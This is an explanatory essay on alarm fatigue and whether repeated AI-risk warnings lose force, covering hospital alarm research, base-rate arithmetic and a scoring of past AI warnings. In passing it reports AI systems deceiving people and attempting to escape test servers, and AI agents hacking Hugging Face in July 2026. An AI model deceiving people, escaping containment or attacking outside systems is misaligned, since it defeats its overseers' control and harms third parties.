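# Alarm fatigue and repeated warnings about AI risk

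## What alarm fatigue is and why it matters for AI risk

Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond less or more slowly to warnings after receiving many that needed no action. Hospital researchers have studied it closely because bedside monitors sound so often that staff may respond late, turn the volume down or switch the alarm off. It can also occur with other frequent warnings, such as those from weather services, security software or fire alarms in a block of flats. Researchers, companies and campaigners have warned about artificial intelligence (AI) for years, and no catastrophe has followed so far. Some writers on AI fear that alarm fatigue is now weakening people's response to these warnings.

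Even medicine has no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and built a working definition from their common themes, in which repeated exposure to frequent or non-actionable alarms overloads the senses, strains the emotions and gradually dulls the response, so that help may come late. They also note that too many true alarms can cause this, as can too many false ones, so even someone whose warnings are always right can wear out an audience.

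### False, non-actionable and minor

A warning can need no action for different reasons. A *false alarm* warns of an event that does not happen, as when a smoke detector goes off over burnt toast. A *non-actionable alarm* may be correct but requires nothing of the person who receives it, such as a child-abduction alert from a city fifteen hours' drive away. A *true but minor warning* precedes a real event that does little harm, such as a flood that covers a footpath and recedes by evening.

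The international standard for medical alarms counts an alarm as actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to stop a patient from getting worse. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms meet this definition. Many of the others are accurate. In an example from *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*, a patient's oxygen level or heart rate changes and returns to normal within seconds. The monitor has detected a real change, but the nurse who walks over has no need to intervene.

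Whether an alarm is actionable also depends on who hears it. When a developer reports that its model tried to escape from a test server, the engineers in charge of that server have work to do, but someone who reads about it in a newspaper does not.

Someone who keeps a rough count of the times they were told to worry and came to no harm will count false alarms, non-actionable alarms and true but minor warnings together, though each does different damage. A false alarm gives the listener some reason to doubt the warner. A non-actionable alarm takes up the listener's time but doesn't hurt the warner's record. A true but minor warning may teach the listener that a flood, or an AI incident, is survivable, and they may then assume the same of a much larger one.

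### Four reasons a response fades

*Habituation* is the automatic decline of attention to a repeated stimulus, such as a warning, whether or not people believe it. The standard definition excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles, so habituation counts as a simple form of learning. *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research, takes this definition from a 2009 paper by Rankin and colleagues. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which the time users spent attending to an on-screen message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three showings.

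People seem to get used to repeated messages even when the content is frightening. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 22 people while showing them 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots, six times each. Some brain regions responded more strongly to the warnings, including the anterior insula, which earlier work links to anticipating bad events. But in those regions, the response to the warnings faded with repetition much as the response to the screenshots did. The participants only had to say whether each image was common in their experience, so the result concerns attention and doesn't show whether they would have obeyed a warning.

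*Learning in Plants*, a paper on the mimosa, lists the general features of habituation, including two ways to reverse it. The response recovers after a long pause, and a strong new stimulus restores it at once, although that stimulus also loses its effect if it is repeated. According to the same list, habituation develops faster when the stimulus is weak and frequent, and it spreads to similar stimuli. A steady run of mild, similar warnings about AI is therefore close to the worst pattern for avoiding habituation.

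The *cry-wolf effect* works through belief. People trust a warner less, or act less on a warning, because what earlier warnings predicted did not happen. In ordinary life this is hard to tell apart from habituation, since both grow with the number of warnings. An experiment on wild Australian magpies comes close to separating them. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, Silvestri, Morgan and Ridley (2019) played each of eight birds the alarm call of one member of its group eight times while a rubber snake moved nearby, and the call of another member eight times with no snake in view. After the first call, the birds spent similar shares of their time on the lookout, 72% with the snake and 59% without. After the eighth, they spent 56% with the snake and 9% without.

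Habituation to the sound alone would have lowered both figures similarly. Seeing the snake might have kept the birds alert, so the researchers tested them again ten minutes later with a single call from each group member and no snake. The birds were still more watchful after the call that had earlier come with a snake. The sample was small, at eight birds, and Silvestri and colleagues leave open whether magpies judge individual callers.

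When people have stopped believing warnings, better accuracy would help restore their belief, and changing what the warner claims might too, but a louder or fresher signal would not. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a paper on volcano warnings, argues that compliance falls most when people treat alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk.

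People can overlook even a believable and novel warning when other warnings and tasks *compete for their limited attention*. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested this explanation against desensitisation in the electronic records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But acceptance of new reminders did not decline in the months after their introduction, whereas desensitisation would predict a decline.

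Ancker and colleagues point out that the remedy for overload is to send fewer uninformative alerts, while the remedy for desensitisation is to retire old alerts or change how they look. Their test of desensitisation rested on only six new reminders, and an earlier study they cite did find a decline, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitisation remains possible even in their own field.

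Attention may also run short over months. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that worry about one threat leaves less for others. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites other work in which climate worry did fall, and calls the evidence mixed. There is stronger evidence that demands compete for attention within a single busy moment than that large public concerns compete with each other.

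Finally, people may believe a warning and pay attention to it, but do nothing because they expect someone else to act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context* suggests it as a possible reason why e-mail requests sent to many people at once go unanswered. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a halt to frontier AI development. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they worry about a version of this in which readers decide that things will be fine without their help now that the warning is out.

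*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the bystander effect did not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies, and a study of street-camera footage from three countries in which someone stepped in nine times out of ten. But readers of an AI warning, unlike people at a street fight, mostly cannot see the danger or one another. The natural remedy is to address a warning to a particular person or organization and ask for a specific action.

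Misjudging why people ignore warnings can make the problem worse. A warner who thinks the audience is bored will issue a more dramatic warning, but if people actually disbelieve the warnings, another dramatic one that no event follows will deepen their disbelief. Issuing fewer warnings achieves nothing if people believe the warnings but assume a regulator is handling the risk.

### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alarms

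Warners of rare events cannot easily escape the cry-wolf effect by being more careful, and the reason is arithmetical. The *base rate* of an event is its frequency among all the cases that a detector examines. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alarms that turn out to be real:

PPV = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of cases that are critical, s is the chance of an alarm in a critical case, and f is the chance of an alarm in any other case. The numerator is the share of cases with a correct alarm, and the denominator adds the share with a false alarm.

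Suppose an invented detector examines 100,000 cases, with p = 0.1%, s = 90% and f = 5%. There are 100 critical cases, and the detector catches 90. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless cases, or 4,995. Of the 5,085 alarms in total, 90 are real, which is about 1.8%, or one in 57. Although the detector stays silent in 95% of harmless cases, 98% of its alarms are false. This 98% is the *false alarm ratio*, which is easy to confuse with f, the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm.

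Even if the detector caught every critical case, the PPV would rise only to 2.0%. Cutting f from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 15%. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one false alarm in about 1,100 harmless cases. The original detector is still useful, because an alarm from it raises the chance of a critical case nearly eighteenfold.

Designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds low to miss as little as possible, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains, and operators who meet the resulting false alarms come to trust the system less and respond more slowly. *Diagnostic tool or screening programme?* raises a similar worry about testing people without symptoms for COVID-19 while few are infected. People who isolate unnecessarily may stop complying, and may still not comply in a later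 wave when the danger is real.

How much a run of false alarms should lower belief in a warning depends on how likely the warner said disaster was. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a listener who gives even odds to two theories, one in which each new step carries a 2% chance of disaster and one in which it carries none. After three steps without disaster, the probability of the 2% theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%. If that theory had put the chance at 90% per step, the same three steps would have reduced its probability to about one in a thousand.

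Nobody knows p, s or f for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. But if critical cases are rare among the many models and incidents that might prompt a warning, even a competent warner will raise many false alarms. A record of false alarms is then weak evidence, on its own, about whether the next warning is right, unless the earlier warnings claimed near-certainty.

### Many moderate steps

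The arithmetic above treats p as fixed, but the risk may grow as AI systems become more capable. Alexander compares the situation to a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may be unsafe, then repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient takes each dose without harm, laughs at the doctor, and dies at 1,000 mg. The argument works only for risks that rise step by step towards a threshold. Alexander thinks AI is one of these risks, but he doesn't apply the argument to a pundit who predicts a dictatorship before every election. He also admits that repeated false alarms about President Biden's mental decline lulled him into ignoring later warnings.

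If the danger from AI does arrive like this, through many moderate steps and no single unmistakable event, people may learn from the early steps to ignore the later ones. In *The Lemoine Effect*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems have already deceived people and tried to escape, but so feebly that they seemed to threaten nobody, and that researchers are now "inoculated against concern". They predict that a slightly more determined escape attempt will not be news. They name the pattern after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient.

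The opposing view is that moderate incidents prepare people. Its supporters think the public and politicians lack information more than concern, so a *warning shot*, an AI incident serious enough to show a larger danger but not itself catastrophic, could get them to pay attention. It could also open discussion of measures that had seemed unachievable, such as mandatory oversight.

The two sides partly disagree about whether anyone learns from an incident. In 1967 a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 on the ground. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon did so. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this to argue that AI developers are in a worse position, because when a model misbehaves they retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. They also describe the reaction to AI incidents up to August 2025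 as a collective shrug. But they grant that those incidents were small and that many took place in contrived tests. A fully alert audience might have shrugged as well, so the reaction is not strong evidence of alarm fatigue.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that everyday use of AI may slowly narrow people's perspectives and weaken their independent judgment without any single event that is clearly harmful. The paper offers this as a mechanism to investigate. If the mechanism is real, there would be no obvious moment to sound an alarm.

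This leaves two questions. The first is whether attention to AI risk has eroded as warnings and moderate incidents have accumulated. The second is whether that history would weaken the response to a *critical warning*, which is a warning of a danger so grave that the harm from a late or missing response could not be repaired. The answers could differ. A nurse who no longer looks up at a brief dip in oxygen may still run when a patient's heart stops. Conversely, people who tell pollsters they are very worried about AI may still do nothing when a warning calls for action.

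## Sorting past AI warnings by what became of them

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, has said that AI safety advocates have a crying-wolf problem. Companies keep releasing new systems, the world does not end, and people start to discount the predictions. Many commentators agree, though they seldom cite a particular prediction that failed. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the warners claimed, and their claims vary widely.

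### How to score a warning

To score a warning, one needs to know:

1. who issued it, and whether the words are theirs or a journalist's;
2. what event they described, including any "if", "could" or "may";
3. the date by which it would happen, or the condition under which it would;
4. how likely they said it was;
5. what happened afterwards, including anything people did because of the warning.

A warning that names no recognisable event, or gives neither a date nor a condition, is *too vague to score*. If the date is still ahead or the condition is unmet, the warning is *not yet due*. If the event happened but did little harm, the warning was *true but minor*. If the date passed and nothing happened, either the warning was a *false alarm* or the danger was *averted by the response*. A warning can also be *followed by a catastrophe*, but this has not yet happened with AI.

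The stated likelihood matters because, as Alexander's 2% example showed, a few cases without a disaster are weak evidence against someone who warned of one but thought it unlikely. A long run of forecasts is much more informative.

There can be no track record of correct warnings about human extinction, because nobody would be left to record one. Anyone alive to look back will find that every extinction warning has "failed", whether the risk was tiny or large. This doesn't excuse failed warnings about jobs, markets or misuse, because people would be around to see those come true.

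### GPT-2 and the misuse that did not appear

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write a page or more of coherent prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company was releasing only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam, but it gave no date or probability for any of this. It called its release decision an experiment and added, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

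The next day, the Independent covered GPT-2 under the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). OpenAI's announcement does not contain the word "dangerous". According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big, bad text generator?*, coverage immediately centered on the decision to withhold the model, and few outlets discussed the research itself.

OpenAI then released increasingly large versions over nine months, ending with the full model in November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* summarises what OpenAI and its partners had learned by then. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 further on extremist material and shown that the model could produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more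 than the 6.72 they gave a version half its size. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not know of every threat.

So the capability was real, but the misuse did not visibly follow. "False alarm" is the fairest label for the warning about GPT-2 itself, but it was a mild one because OpenAI had claimed only that misuse was possible.

The same announcement also contained the broader claim that new technologies were making fake content and disinformation cheaper to produce. That claim has held up better. The science writer Philip Ball, who is scathing about talk of AI extinction, wrote in Prospect in 2026 that AI is already polluting the flow of information with "slop". This harm is minor compared with the catastrophes others have warned about, though Ball would probably disagree that it is minor.

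### When prevention looks like a false alarm

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 is a weak explanation for why nobody misused it, because outsiders soon built their own. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, had recreated an open version by August, so anyone determined to misuse such a model could have obtained one before November. Cohen argued that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow copying, since GPT-2 was among the best tools for spotting text it had written.

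The year 2000 computer problem is a harder case. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900, and people feared failures in banks, hospitals and power grids. Programmers spent more than a decade correcting the software. A UN-backed centre tracked each country's readiness, and the United States and Russia worked together to keep a glitch in an early-warning system from setting off a nuclear launch. When 1 January 2000 passed quietly, many people decided the problem had been hype.

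Sceptics can point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less to prepare and also had few serious failures. One answer is that these countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs that suppliers had made for customers elsewhere. The preparations probably averted some of the danger, but it's hard to say how much.

To call a danger averted, we would want evidence that somebody acted because of the warning, that the action addressed the cause, and that others who did nothing fared worse. Evidence of the third kind is rarely available for AI, because when a developer delays a model or adds a safeguard, there is usually no identical model that another company released without the precaution. GPT-2 was unusual because outsiders supplied the comparison. Without one, a warning that worked looks the same as a warning that nobody needed, so the record will make people whose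 warnings were heeded look worse than they were.

### Blake Lemoine's claim about LaMDA

Blake Lemoine's warning was about an AI system that already existed. In June 2022 he sent a message titled "LaMDA is sentient" to a Google mailing list of 200 people. He had been testing LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, for discriminatory speech. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) quotes him as saying, "I know a person when I talk to it." He said he had reached this view as a priest and only afterwards tried experiments to prove it.

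Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it said no. Lemoine said this was because she had never treated it like one, and when she followed his advice on phrasing, the conversation flowed. This suggests that the chatbot's answers reflected how the user addressed it, which would also explain what Lemoine had seen. Google reviewed his evidence that the chatbot was sentient and rejected it. Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

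Lemoine's claim that Google's AI was sentient was a false alarm, as far as anyone can tell. No event could settle this, because there is no agreed test for sentience. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, thought Lemoine had mistaken a program for a person. But she also expected more people to perceive consciousness in such systems and did not expect agreement any time soon, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022).

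On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a pattern they named after Lemoine, in which the most easily alarmed person raises every AI alarm first, too early, and others are right to dismiss it. If this is right, the first warning of each kind will nearly always be a false alarm, even where the danger is real. Lemoine fits the description well, but one case is weak support for a claim about every alarm. His mistake about sentience also has no bearing on whether an AI system can break into a computer, although someone who remembers only that a Google engineer panicked about a chatbot may confuse the two.

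### Two open letters and how people retold them

Critics who accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf often point to two open letters from 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which had 27,565 signatures by early May, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories wrote that advanced AI "can pose profound risks to society and humanity" and asked, among other questions, whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They did not predict a specific event or date, and the six months referred only to the length of the pause.

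The signatories asked the laboratories to pause as a precaution. The laboratories did not pause, more powerful systems followed, and civilisation is still here. This does not prove the signatories wrong, because they had not predicted that civilisation would end, just as someone who recommends smoke detectors has not predicted a fire. Their request can still be criticised as costly or badly argued.

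The extinction statement of May 2023 is shorter still, at one sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the issue with pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence", but he gave no date or probability either.

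People made the statement stronger as they repeated it. The centre's own headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the danger, whereas the signatories had only said how high a priority it deserved. CNN described experts "smashing the red panic button" and pleading for guardrails before it was too late. Three years later, Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, claimed that technologists had long been calling unimaginable risks imminent, and linked to a newspaper report on the statement as evidence. This treated a call for priority, which gave no date, as a forecast whose date had passed.

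### Scenarios with dates

More recent warnings often come as stories that put dates on events. AI 2027, which the non-profit AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows the development of superhuman AI month by month. It reached a large audience. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, compares its style to a thriller and notes that Vice President JD Vance claims to have read it.

The AI 2027 scenario has one ending in which AI kills humanity and another in which developers slow down and people survive. The Business Times' *If everything is an AI crisis, then nothing is* sums it up as a report that superintelligent robots will annihilate mankind by 2030, which leaves out the second ending. The decisive events fall in 2027 and later, so it is too early to score either ending.

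The Business Times column's main target is a February 2026 memo by Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors. The memo described a deflationary slump by 2028 caused by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In the memo, unemployment reaches 10.2% by June 2028, and the software company ServiceNow loses 15% of its contracts while its share price falls 18% by October 2026. Citrini labelled the memo "a scenario, not a prediction", but within a day of publication the S&P 500 index had lost more than 1% and IBM's shares had suffered their worst fall in 25 years.

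The Business Times columnist objects that this label lets the writers make improbable claims without having to defend them. That seems right, because Citrini will get the credit if the slump comes and can say it never predicted one if it doesn't.

Precise details make a scenario more gripping but less likely to come true as written. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Its writers could be right about the general direction and still leave critics with a list of misses. They could prevent much of this criticism by stating which outcome they want to be judged on and how likely they think it is.

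### Where warners did overclaim

Some exaggerations come from the organizations that issue warnings rather than from journalists or critics. In a 2023 report, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed strict rules for a class of models that might threaten humanity's existence if they were seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their makers did not intend. The class started at 10²³ computing operations used in training. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The report did not predict a disaster, but a reader could fairly criticize it for putting an ordinary product of the day in a class associated with extinction.

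Other warners commit to too little. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer, and they take Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to one. The book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a very confident but conditional claim. Nobody can test it until somebody builds a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when that might happen. He may not know, but a warning with no date by which it could be proved wrong gives listeners little help in telling good warners from bad ones.

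The psychologist Gary Marcus, who wants society to work much harder on AI safety, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that forecasts of imminent human-level AI drowned out calmer predictions, and that the government eventually believed the forecasts and tried to seize the technology. He thinks the overclaiming did damage because people believed it, which is nearly the opposite of alarm fatigue.

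### The long history of failed doom

A broader version of the crying-wolf charge includes warnings about things other than AI. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier technological apocalypses that have not destroyed civilisation. Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, recalls the 1960s panic that automation would cause mass unemployment. Instead, new industries emerged and living standards rose. Miron allows that this time could be different but would bet against it. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist, has said that people once thought trains and electricity would end the world.

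The automation panic is a good example of a false alarm because its prediction could have come true but did not. Guo's examples are weaker. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers protested after overhead electric wires killed people, but these were fears of local harm. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Physicists explained in detail why it would not, whereas many leading AI researchers are themselves worried about AI.

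Warnings of nuclear war shouldn't be counted as failed predictions. The weapons still exist, so a war could still happen, and treaties and restraint may have prevented one so far. Even Palladium concedes that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately. The history of such predictions is a reason to start out sceptical, but it cannot show that a particular warning is wrong.

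### Do companies warn in order to sell?

Some critics think the warnings are insincere, or at least convenient. In March 2023 Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, wrote that "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI" serves the marketing strategy of someone in the position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated the remark when Altman signed the extinction statement.

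Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, gives a fuller version. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock-market listings at around a trillion dollars, and investors who pay such prices need to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Warnings that it could end civilisation make it sound that powerful. Serazio, who studies media and culture, accepts that the risks may be real and that the speakers may be sincere, but argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising" whether or not anyone intends it.

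Jones is less generous and calls the warnings "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a product. He blames journalists for repeating them without asking for evidence. His list of failed predictions includes Bill Gates's promise to end spam, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse and Elon Musk's Mars landing. These failed promises are a fair reason to distrust technology executives' forecasts in general, but they are not warnings. Jones also writes that nothing has come of the warnings about job losses and loss of control. Most of those warnings had no date, and a small loss of control did occur in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Jones grants that AI could pose serious risks by helping to build biological weapons or by attacking infrastructure.

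Ball's complaint in Prospect doesn't depend on the warnings being insincere. He thinks the industry sets the terms of the debate, because journalists assume that the people who build AI know best where it is heading. Talk of extinction then, in his view, distracts from existing harms such as job losses, the theft of creative work and the growing power of a few companies. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had pushed out after a dispute over her research on AI ethics, made a similar complaint about the fuss over Lemoine in 2022.

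In 2023 the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the campaign around the extinction statement might be connected with AI executives' calls for regulation, which could give them a say in the laws. By September 2026, in his newsletter Big Technology, he was arguing that such warnings make terrible marketing. Politicians had used the latest ones, from Anthropic researchers, to call for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. He thinks people who speak out may gain from podcasts, book deals and jobs, but that this doesn't invalidate what they say.

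A historical case also counts against the marketing theory. In the 1880s Thomas Edison campaigned to frighten the public about alternating current, which his competitor George Westinghouse sold, while promoting his own direct current as safe. Frightening customers about a rival's product is a much more obvious sales tactic than frightening them about one's own. But an AI company that calls the technology dangerous and itself the careful developer comes closer to Edison's approach, so some companies' warnings may still be marketing.

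Serazio shows how a warning could help a company and Kantrowitz shows how it could hurt one, but neither measures whether warnings raise or lower sales, investment or share prices. Marketing cannot explain all of the warnings. The executives of the major AI companies did not support the pause letter, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

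Distrust of a warner's motives is also different from alarm fatigue. Fatigue grows with the number of warnings, but a listener who thinks a company is advertising will discount its first warning as readily as its fiftieth. Some researchers dismissed OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 as a publicity stunt in 2019, before most of the public had heard any warning from the company. Issuing fewer warnings would not persuade such a listener, but evidence that outsiders can check might, and so might a warning from someone with no product to sell.

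### What the record contains

The table below applies the scoring procedure to ten prominent claims. They are not a random sample, and a different selection would give different totals.

| Warning | Claim | Date or condition | Probability | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | People could misuse the full model | None | None | "No strong evidence of misuse" after nine months | False alarm, mildly worded |
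| OpenAI on language models, 2019 | Fake content is getting cheaper to produce | Already under way | None | AI "slop" spread online | True but minor, though some dispute "minor" |
| Blake Lemoine, 2022 | "LaMDA is sentient" | Already true | Stated as fact | Experts almost all rejected it | False alarm |
| Pause letter, 2023 | AI "can pose profound risks" | None | None | No pause and no catastrophe | Too vague to score |
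| Extinction statement, 2023 | Reducing extinction risk "should be a global priority" | None | None | No catastrophe | Too vague to score |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Superhuman AI, with human extinction in one of two endings | 2027 to about 2030 | None for either ending | Decisive dates still ahead | Not yet due |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | If anyone builds superintelligence | Near certainty | Nobody has built it | Not yet due |
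| Citrini Research, February 2026 | Economic slump with 10.2% unemployment | June 2028 | None; "a scenario, not a prediction" | Shares fell within a day | Not yet due |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | AI agents can slip out of control and attack real targets | Already happened | Stated as fact | A real attack, but no catastrophe | True but minor |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | AI could wipe out humanity | Within ten years | Above 10% | Too early to tell | Not yet due |

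Hubinger's warning is one of the few in the table with both a date and a probability, but the probability deserves some caution. Kantrowitz calls such percentages guesswork that only looks like mathematics. A number lets people check a forecast later, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster had good grounds for it.

Six of the ten claims are either not yet due or too vague to score. Only two are false alarms, and neither predicted a catastrophe. No case clearly belongs under "averted", although that outcome is the most likely to go unnoticed. Taken literally, the charge that AI safety advocates keep predicting disasters that fail to happen is mostly wrong. But newspaper readers don't track each warning, and may well count the unresolved ones as false.

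For that reader, most AI warnings so far have been non-actionable alarms, so the closest comparison is with hospital staff. The smaller group of AI warnings with dates resembles storm warnings, which forecasters issue for a particular place and time. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face resemble tsunami warnings followed by a small wave. The balance could shift quickly, because the dates given in AI 2027 and the Citrini memo fall between 2027 and about 2030. If the predicted events don't happen by then, the record will contain many more plain false alarms, and the evidence from storms will matter more.

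## What hospitals and control rooms show about constant alarms

Hospitals are a good place to study constant alarms because researchers can count the alarms, film how staff respond and check afterwards whether the patient was in danger. Air traffic control has similar records. People in both settings hear many alarms that need no action, but the evidence that this makes them miss the important ones is weaker than accounts of alarm fatigue usually suggest.

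### How a bedside monitor floods a ward

Sensors on an intensive-care patient send heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen level to a monitor. The monitor raises an alarm when any reading stays above its upper limit or below its lower limit for a few seconds. A separate program checks the heart's electrical signal for dangerous patterns. If it detects no beat for five or six seconds, for example, it sounds the alarm for a stopped heart until someone silences it.

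A tighter alarm limit gives earlier notice of trouble but also picks up more harmless variation. The case for tight limits is strong, because a missed emergency can kill, while a needless alarm means a short walk for a nurse. But monitors check patients so often that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If a monitor makes ten checks a minute and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of them, a single bed produces 144 false alarms a day from 14,400 checks.

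Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors at the 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two patients for twelve hours would hear one about every four minutes.

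Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the stored traces, and judged 88.8% of them false. A patient brushing their teeth can shake the electrodes enough to produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm. One patient with a faint electrical signal accounted for 45% of the alarms they checked, but even if all of those were false, so were about 80% of the other patients' alarms.

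Many of the accurate alarms were not useful either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping properly, but guidelines advise against drug treatment for episodes shorter than 30 seconds. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for it that month. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 of the alarms were true, and only 12 of those were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

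Some of the alarms came from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient's heart rate stayed between 130 and 135 beats a minute while the upper limit was set to the hospital's default of 130, which a nurse could have raised to 150. Together with repeated alarms for an irregular rhythm that staff already knew about, this produced 211 alarms an hour for six days.

### Do more alarms slow the response?

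Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not time the response to them. By early 2016 only two studies had linked heavy exposure to alarms with slower responses. For one of them, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. Reviewers who watched the film judged that 87% of the alarms about a patient's condition in intensive care, and 99% of those on the ward, had needed no action.

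The researchers then timed how long nurses took to come in or look through a window after an alarm that might have signalled a threat to life and that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
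|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold between the lowest and highest groups, though the highest group contained only 27 alarms. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower.

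The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for how ill the patients or how busy the nurses were, and either could explain the pattern. A nurse who has checked a child three times in an hour and found a loose sensor each time also has good reason not to hurry to the fourth alarm. Bonafide and colleagues conclude only that alarm fatigue could explain their findings.

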